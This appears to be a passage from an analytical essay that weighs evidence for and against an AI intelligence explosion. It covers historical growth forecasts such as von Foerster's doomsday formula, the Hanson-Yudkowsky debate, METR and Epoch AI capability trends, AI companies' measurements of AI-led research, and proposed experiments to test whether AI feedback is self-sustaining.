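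Modis tries to rule that out by arguing that growth can't have a serious impact on society until it has reached about 10% of its potential. The technologies Kurzweil writes about already have such an impact, so they should have no more than about a 14-fold increase left. This is the weak step in the argument because it relies on an analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can easily destroy while they are small, and on three examples of growth in American oil, world population and transistors.

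The transistors have since gone wrong. Modis expected the number on a chip to rise at most eightfold from its 2012 level before hitting the ceiling. Poulson, the Intel processor that he marked on his chart for that year, had about 3 billion, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. The best chip of 2022 had 114 billion. (It consisted of two chips joined together, but half of 114 billion is still more than double the ceiling.)

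His method has worked elsewhere. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited spread. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s, and the later data followed it closely.

We can't easily know in advance which kind of case we are in, because the logistic equation doesn't determine its own ceiling. When Modis fits the curve to world population data from 1900 onwards, population levels off below about 10 billion. When he fits it to data from the time of Christ, in 50-year steps, the ceiling is 1,750 billion, around the year 2700. He stresses that the second figure is very uncertain, but changing the starting date and time step raises the ceiling by a factor of more than 170.

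Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new curve to begin as the old one flattens. Modis replies that the whole sequence lies inside a larger S-curve. Modis may well be right, but the larger curve might not flatten until after an intelligence explosion.

### Infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known test of an accelerating trend came this November. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave a formula in which world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

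Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans were different because they can communicate and cooperate. More people would form a stronger coalition against nature, which would improve living conditions and make the population grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, and got

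N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where N is the population, t is the date and t₀ is doomsday. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday.

The fit was very good for such a simple formula, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The fit had also been stable. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper added that its forecast extended the period on record by only 4%, but by the formula almost all of the growth would happen in that last 4%.

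This is how the formula compares with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The real population stayed ahead of the formula's prediction for three decades. International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's bibliography lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Another Doomsday?* says that population began to fall behind in about 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994. The real population and the prediction were so close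 then that small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

The trend had broken much earlier. The formula implied growth of 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.7% in 1990. But the actual growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The peak was a little over 2%, and the UN projects 0.83% for this year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). In 1987 population was still ahead of the formula's schedule even though its growth rate had been falling for two decades, so anyone who watched only the total would have learned of the failure about 30 years late.

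Growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In the formula, greater prosperity makes the population grow faster, but in the twentieth century greater prosperity came with slower growth.

Von Foerster might not have been embarrassed by this. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and on its last page the paper recommended cutting the average family to just over two children. TIME (1960) reported that he didn't really believe in an infinite population. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never revealed whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

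World population is now about 8.3 billion by the UN's projections. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts it at about 8.2 billion and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Victor Yakovenko (2025) tried to correct the formula. He finds that the hyperbolic curve fits only the years from 1700 to 2000, after thousands of years of slower growth. Instead of growing to infinity, the population in his forecast peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls by 2.4 billion to 5.82 billion by 2062. The UN's population figures are already above that peak, though he uses World Bank data, which run slightly lower. His curve fits the past three centuries well, but von Foerster's curve also fit the previous two millennia well, and its forecast still failed.

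This failure counts heavily against any argument for an intelligence explosion that relies on a well-fitting curve alone. But Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes it as a break in one link of a loop. More people produced more technology, which supported more people, until richer societies stopped having larger families. AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers, since programs can be copied regardless of how many children people want. That seems right, although the AI loop could also break, including at links nobody has thought to watch.

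### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of past

World population is only one possible reference class. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about which historical reference class to use.

Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate rose more than 200-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. If machine intelligence caused a third jump of similar size, the economy would double every few weeks or months.

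Hanson also expected dramatic change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would happen. Farming and industry spread through many places and depended on numerous small innovations, which people traded and copied. Hanson expected machine intelligence to develop the same way, with growth shared across an economy. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed everyone else.

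Yudkowsky relied on a causal account of human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection produced the difference without foresight. The gap in technology between the two species is far larger, so he inferred that modest improvements in a brain's design can have enormous effects. An AI system could also redesign itself, which evolving brains could not do. People had essentially the same brains throughout Hanson's three eras, so Yudkowsky thought those eras were little help in predicting what would happen once the brain itself began to change.

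Hanson thought this method unreliable because plausible mechanisms are very easy to invent. He wanted new concepts to work on familiar cases, where people can check them, before anyone applied them to the distant future. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on a lot of data, but nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement that way.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's method worked only when the new case resembled past ones. For example, if students usually finish their theses late, a student should expect to finish late too, even if they plan to finish on time. But when something is new, people can disagree endlessly about which past cases it resembles. He accepted that reasoning about causes would support only rough conclusions, but he preferred those to a precise number from the wrong set of past cases.

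Hanson and Yudkowsky each correctly identified a weakness in the other's argument. Hanson generalised from two jumps, which are too few to show how large a third would be. His forecast also depends on which events he chose to compare. Electricity and computers transformed whole industries without making the economy double every few months. Yudkowsky had one example, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and it is ambiguous. Much of that difference must come from knowledge that accumulated later, because humans had roughly modern brains for well over a hundred thousand years before they built cities.

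Each method also depends on the other. Hanson needs a view about what caused past jumps in growth to decide whether AI belongs with farming or with electricity, and Yudkowsky needs past cases to test his claims about causes. They disagreed mostly about which of the two had weaker support.

### Inventions that people use

Historians of technology have argued for decades against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and society has to adapt. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives an example of a trend that looked natural but depended on what buyers wanted. The guidance systems in American nuclear missiles became steadily more accurate because parts of the armed forces wanted to hit small targets and paid for the improvements. Airliners used closely related systems, but their accuracy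 largely stopped improving because airlines had little use for more of it, and manufacturers worked on reliability and cost instead.

This engineering evidence supports Popper's point that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. It undermines the claim that a singularity is inevitable, because people could stop funding the work that sustains the trend, though it doesn't show that they will.

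David Edgerton makes a different complaint in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), that most histories of technology are histories of invention and leave out what people used. The German army relied on more than a million horses in the Second World War, though the war is better remembered for rockets and the atomic bomb. The world makes more bicycles than cars each year, and burns far more coal than it did in the age of steam. Edgerton also thinks we should judge a technology's importance by comparing it with the alternatives. The economist Robert Fogel estimated that without railways the American economy of 1890 would have been only a few per cent smaller, because canals and wagons could have done much of the work.

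A milestone chart lists first appearances, so Edgerton's objection applies to it directly. Even if inventions came faster and faster, daily life might not change at the same pace. Kurzweil partly answers this by arguing that adoption has sped up too. By his figures, the telephone took about 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, and the World Wide Web took about seven. But the Web spread through telephone lines and computers that people already had.

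The objection matters less for Good's loop than for the claim that the loop would cause a break in human history. An AI company that finds a better training method can use it within months, without waiting for the public, but a break in history would require hospitals, farms and governments to adopt what the machines invented.

### The likeness to prophecy

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci finds that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In this pattern, believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and a weak body, and they expect a sudden break, after which the faithful will live in a perfect world with new, incorruptible bodies. In Kurzweil's version of the singularity, people escape death by moving their minds into machines, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome.

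An idea's origins don't show that it is false. Johannes Kepler was looking for the harmony that God had put into the heavens when he found his third law of planetary motion, and the law is still correct. Predictions of doom also have a long religious history, but we don't dismiss a warning about an asteroid for that reason. We have to study machines to find out whether they can improve machines.

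This reply works against anyone who treats Geraci's comparison as a refutation. But it doesn't weaken MacKenzie's evidence or Edgerton's, since neither depends on where the idea came from. It also doesn't answer the worry about milestones, which is about how people put the charts together.

The comparison itself is also partly valid. People who badly want to escape death may be too generous when they choose milestones or estimate dates, which is a good reason to check their evidence more carefully than usual, especially where it depends on judgement. This concern applies less to Good's six steps, which contain no date and no promise of eternal life, and hardly at all to measurements that other people can repeat.

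### Two measured trends in AI

Recent AI has produced trends of that kind. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depends much less on hindsight than a list of milestones does, but its growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the doubling times below. The other columns show what each would mean if it continued, including the time from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours).

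| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From five hours to a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. This could be because growth is faster than exponential, or because the growth rate rose once, around 2024, and growth was exponential before and after. The later trends are also based on fewer models, so one or two unusual results can change them a lot.

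Later estimates don't show the doubling time shrinking further. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success in 80% of attempts. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. Both are longer than 89 days, though different measures and methods might account for some of the difference. METR also reduced some recent values by up to 20% in March 2026 after correcting its modelling.

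METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the time horizons of new models. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tests. If growth has sped up or slowed down since then, this measure may not show it.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no such limit yet, and it looks more like a single change of pace. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its figures from September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The rate also depends on the starting date. It was about 12 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but about 16 if the period starts with GPT-5 in August 2025.

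A steady rise on this index could still reflect exponential growth in some other quantity, since the choice of scale is arbitrary. But if AI had been increasingly speeding up its own development, we might expect the index's rise to have kept accelerating after 2024, and so far there is little sign of that. Von Foerster's formula is a reason to watch the growth rate more closely than the latest record score. That rate is harder to measure for AI than it was for population, because two years of data include only a handful of leading models.

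## What evidence could settle the matter

More data would help, but perhaps less than hoped. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Some participants expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Others expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that deciding between these views in advance will be difficult, because people on each side can explain away the evidence against their view.

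For example, leading models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that scores will jump once engineers fix it. The same disagreement could arise if AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. Those who expect fast progress could argue that each automated task helps to automate the next. Those who expect a plateau could reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and mark, so the models are only reaching the plateau sooner.

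Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might go:

- AI takes over more and more research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- AI takes over just as much research, but the gains run out.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
- New tasks that only humans can do keep appearing as the old ones go.

In all four, AI's share of today's research tasks rises at first. A rising share is therefore poor evidence for any one of them.

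### Neptune and Vulcan

Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, as elsiejang1 points out in *Underdetermination at the frontier*. One source of it is the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which holds that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction also depends on background assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, the scientist can give up either the hypothesis or one of those assumptions, and logic doesn't dictate which.

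In the 1840s, astronomers kept getting the orbit of Uranus wrong. Their predictions relied on Newton's laws and on the assumption that they knew about all the planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, dropped the assumption, and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory either, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with general relativity, so this time Newton's theory had been wrong.

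Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Neptune and Vulcan, and nobody could have known beforehand that only Neptune existed. But he told other astronomers where to look, so they could check. Blaming the software for the models' poor results is a much weaker defence than proposing another planet, unless the person doing so also predicts how well the models will do with better software, and by when.

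### Is either side degenerating?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this difference into a test. He thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. These adjustments are normal, and the programme is progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if they only explain failures after the event. The search for Neptune was progressive, whereas continuing to invent reasons why Vulcan was hard to see would have been degenerating.

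In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the intelligence explosion argument is the claim that better AI will speed up AI research enough to keep the process going. People who expect an explosion can change their predicted dates without giving up this claim, and they have often done so. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Postponing the date every time it passes suggests what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

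For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI would first help with programming and then do more and more research by itself. AI companies' reports over the following year fit the early part of that path, but all four of the workshop's scenarios share that part, so the reports don't help distinguish between them.

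Sceptics' central claim is that some bottleneck will stop the process, and they can keep that claim while changing which bottleneck they name. A former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember the old arguments for why progress would stop, and remember them turning out false. A sceptic who replaces each failed bottleneck with a new one can look as if they are only protecting the claim from failed predictions. But by Amdahl's law, removing one bottleneck should expose the next, so a sceptic who moves from programming to experiments may be applying the theory correctly. Which of these they are doing depends on whether they named experiments as a bottleneck before programming stopped being one.

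I would therefore apply Lakatos's test to individual forecasters rather than to whole camps, which contain both careful and careless people. Even then, we couldn't use the test to decide when to give up on a degenerating programme, because such a programme can recover and Lakatos set no deadline.

### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. Most things that grow quickly soon slow down, so he regards very fast growth over a long period as an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. We can express this with Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

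odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false).

Suppose some new evidence is 20 times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who previously gave an explosion a 1% chance should now give it 17%, while someone who gave it 20% should now give it 83%. They agree about the evidence and have both reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about whether to expect an explosion.

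A lot depends on why the starting probability should be low. Thorstad relies on the record of growth in general. Hanson would look instead at the two great jumps in economic growth, which make a third seem less strange. Someone persuaded by Good could object that the booms and busts of rabbit populations are irrelevant, because rabbits don't design better rabbits. Thorstad could answer that people caught up in a boom usually find a reason to think theirs is different.

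A good theory can sometimes outweigh an unfavorable historical record. In 1939 no explosive had come close to destroying a city by itself, and someone who looked only at the history of explosives would have thought an atomic bomb very unlikely. But physicists that year found that splitting a uranium nucleus released more than one neutron on average, and each neutron could split another nucleus. They still had many engineering problems to solve, but a measurement now supported the idea of a chain reaction. Defenders of the intelligence explosion also have the idea of a chain reaction, but they need a comparable measurement to raise its probability in the same way.

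Sceptics who predict that AI progress will continue at its present speed also need evidence, although less than those who predict an explosion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Ten more years at the lower rate would multiply it by about a million. That growth must surely slow at some point, and AI progress would then probably slow too unless something else made up for it.

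Bayes' rule also shows why the workshop's finding matters. If both sides expect AI to do a growing share of research, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and no amount of such evidence should change anyone's view much.

### The record of AI forecasts

Expert judgement may not settle the matter either. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts had been poor at judging when AI would arrive. In a collection of 95 dated predictions, more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and the experts' dates were much like everyone else's. This isn't very surprising, because someone who predicts AI in 20 years may have to wait that long to find out whether they were right, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day.

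In large surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers rated the explosion argument, which held that once AI did nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In each survey, roughly half of those who answered gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

But the answers to these surveys depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two forecasts can be reconciled, but the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The surveys are now mostly useful as a record of what researchers thought before AI did much research.

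Field and colleagues' interviews are more recent and include participants' reasons. Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

There are two obvious explanations. Company researchers see new models early, and have watched progress from close up. They also work for businesses that need investors, and people who already believe in fast progress are more likely to join. Academics have their own pressures: one said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". We can't separate knowledge from incentives with 25 interviews, especially as 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part. (Field and colleagues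 also used Claude, a product of one of the companies concerned, to sort some of the answers into categories.)

Experts can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. The benchmark results alone don't justify an earlier date, because experts who underestimate how fast test scores will rise may still be right about how long it takes to turn high scores into useful work.

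Cunningham and colleagues cite the forecast that comes closest to this question. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Even 8% is too high to ignore for something this important.

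The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI does research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027 and later improves itself faster than people can follow. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that pace, the events predicted for late 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

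That is a respectable score for such a specific forecast, and the project deserves credit for publishing it. But the score covers only the period before the predicted intelligence explosion, and a forecaster who expected AI to improve quickly and then stall would have made many of the same predictions in 2025.

### What the companies have measured

Direct measurements of AI research avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rerun the code behind published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and says that measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

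In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

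Here are the index and some other measurements. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the others, and Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's spending.

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic, from internal records | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
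| Choosing better than humans in research decisions | Anthropic | 50% of the time for 2025 models, 64% for a 2026 model |
| Gain in productivity from AI | Anthropic staff, estimating their own | About fourfold |
| Gain in productivity from AI | Technical workers, estimating their own for METR | 1.4-fold to twofold |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | OpenAI | Near zero to about $600, February to August 2026 |

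All six suggest that AI is doing much more of the work, but none measures how much faster research is going. Engineers can merge eight times as many lines without making eight times as much progress, and spending on agents is a cost, not a measure of output. People are also bad at judging their own productivity. An earlier METR study found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower, even though the programmers believed they had worked faster.

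Five of the six come from companies measuring themselves. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively, for example to attract investment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. It wants other companies to publish comparable figures, which would at least show whether the rise is limited to Anthropic.

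Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research, which is consistent with the index. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's collaboration on other tasks should increase that figure, but some of the work it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

The absence of a doubling is evidence against an explosion already being well under way, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Burtsev points out that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that progress can be fast without any self-amplification. If the reproduction number were 1.1, just above the threshold, an extra 1% improvement would grow to only 2.6% after ten development cycles, which nobody would notice among all the other changes. Conversely, a company could double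 its pace of progress just by buying enough chips. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the feedback itself.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a researcher at METR, made a first attempt in mid-2026. They asked whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would need such acceleration, but the acceleration wouldn't necessarily amount to an explosion, because it could be slight or soon stop.

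In their model, the strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms.

If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

The return to research is the ratio of growth in the efficiency of algorithms to growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 1. They set the last number at 6.5 because multiplying effective training computation by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

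Nobody has measured the middle number properly, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They then make a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

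Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale (for pretraining only) to tenfold (for every stage of development). The table below shows how much the result depends on the inputs. It uses these estimates in their formula, along with the lower productivity gains from METR's survey, and keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year.

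| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the nine combinations is above 1, and it uses the highest estimate of both quantities. So the conclusion is fairly robust to these two inputs, but it could still be wrong. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, a true gain slightly below fourfold would bring the result back below 1, and one slightly above fourfold would put it well above 1.

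A bigger problem is that 9% is an average over 16 points. Suppose the first 12 points doubled research productivity and the last four doubled it again. The total gain would still be fourfold, but each of the first 12 points would have added about 6% and each of the last four about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to have risen in roughly this way, though they don't know by how much. The average is therefore much less reassuring about the past few months than about the past two years.

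The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a later model but don't have the data to estimate it. The loop would make acceleration easier, although chips take time to manufacture.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I think they are right to be cautious. The measured feedback is probably too weak at present, but nobody knows how quickly it is strengthening.

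### Experiments that could separate the views

Better statistics on past progress may not help much. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to AI research, the ratio λ/β in the growth equation, and found that plausible values fell both above and below the threshold of 1. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But language models also rely on ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that helps train deep networks, and a count of papers on language omits that work.

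Their estimates also depended on an assumption about computing power. If AI supplies far more research labour while computing power for experiments stays the same, one standard formula cuts all their estimates to a third, which puts them all below 1. This is an example of the Duhem-Quine problem, because the same record supports an explosion or rules it out depending on a background assumption that the record doesn't test.

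Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments, such as giving researchers different amounts of computing power at random and seeing how much this affects what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying research labour as well, perhaps using AI instead of extra people to save money. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

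Doubling is probably too small a change, though. In the formula Whitfill and Wu used, with labour and computing power equally important to begin with, doubling labour alone raises research output by 47% if the two are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2.58) and by 33% if they are poor ones (an elasticity of 0.5). No manager could reliably tell these apart. With ten times the labour, output rises 4.6-fold if they are good substitutes and 1.8-fold if they are poor ones, a difference that is much easier to see. A tenfold increase might be affordable with AI agents, though it would be prohibitively expensive with human researchers.

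Another experiment could measure how much progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new methods on old and new data, then compare the four combinations. If the new data accounts for most of the improvement, an explosion through software alone becomes less likely, because data can be slow and costly to collect. But that result wouldn't be conclusive, since AI might also get good at producing data. An employee of a leading company told the CSET workshop that he had used AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

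These are the main proposals, with the results that each side should expect if it is right.

| Experiment or measurement | If an explosion is likely | If a plateau is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten times the AI labour, with the same computing power | Output rises several-fold | Output barely doubles |
| Test old and new methods on old and new data | New methods matter most, or AI can make the data | Data matters most, and people have to supply it |
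| Try methods from small models on very large ones | Most still work | Many fail, so large experiments remain necessary |
| Give researchers newer or older models at random | Productivity rises by more than 15% per index point | It rises by less, and the gain stops growing |
| Track what human researchers do | Their remaining tasks disappear | New tasks keep replacing the old ones |
| Try AI researchers on work outside AI | They learn it from little data | They need a lot of new data for each field |

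The last row is about the consequences of an explosion more than its likelihood. AI might improve itself very quickly and still be of limited use in a hospital or factory. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants disagreed about this too.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle everything. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it, and they would rather use the chips for their next product. Either side could also explain away a bad result. If extra AI labour barely helped, someone who expects an explosion could say that the next model will design better experiments. If it helped a lot, a sceptic could say that the easy discoveries will soon run out. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what would count against them, as some of the researchers Field and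 colleagues interviewed were willing to do. One wanted to see AI invent a new way of refining trained models and show that it worked on a model with 30 billion parameters. Another wanted AI to improve at judging research ideas in fields it hadn't trained on.

The evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from programming, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting the direction of a whole research programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warn that there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before AI can do everything. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking other signs in the meantime, such as the share of a company's research budget spent on capital rather than staff.

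The randomised trial of newer and older models looks like the best place to start, because it measures the number that Cunningham and colleagues are missing and doesn't require an enormous training run. Models five points apart would be a better choice than models one point apart, because the threshold would then be a doubling of research productivity rather than a 15% difference, which is hard to detect. A company could repeat the trial with each major release to learn whether the feedback was getting stronger as well as how strong it was.

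## Reformulated versions of the argument

Defenders can also reduce the evidence they need by claiming less. I. J. Good expected machines to far surpass human intelligence, and most later versions added the claim that growth would keep accelerating. Some recent defenders drop one or both of these claims. They think a short burst of very fast AI progress would be dangerous enough, and that the usual objections are much weaker against this narrower claim.

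### What the newer versions claim

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, take this approach in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that "a period of rapid technological progress" will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis has stronger arguments for it and weaker objections against it than a strong version, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about machine learning and a new mathematical model. When announcing the paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) said that the hypothesis has more good arguments for it, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

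Their definition leaves out most of Good's argument. AI only has to contribute to research, so it doesn't need to surpass every human at everything. The definition also doesn't require Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because a few large improvements could produce a period of rapid progress even if all the later ones were tiny.

But "contribute" and "rapid" are both vague. AI already contributes to AI research, so on a generous reading the period should have started by now. And unless someone specifies how rapid the progress must be, and for how long, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

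Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a more definite forecast. They start from AI that can do all AI research by itself, and consider only progress from better software, without more chips. They estimate a 60% chance that the resulting explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, in one year.

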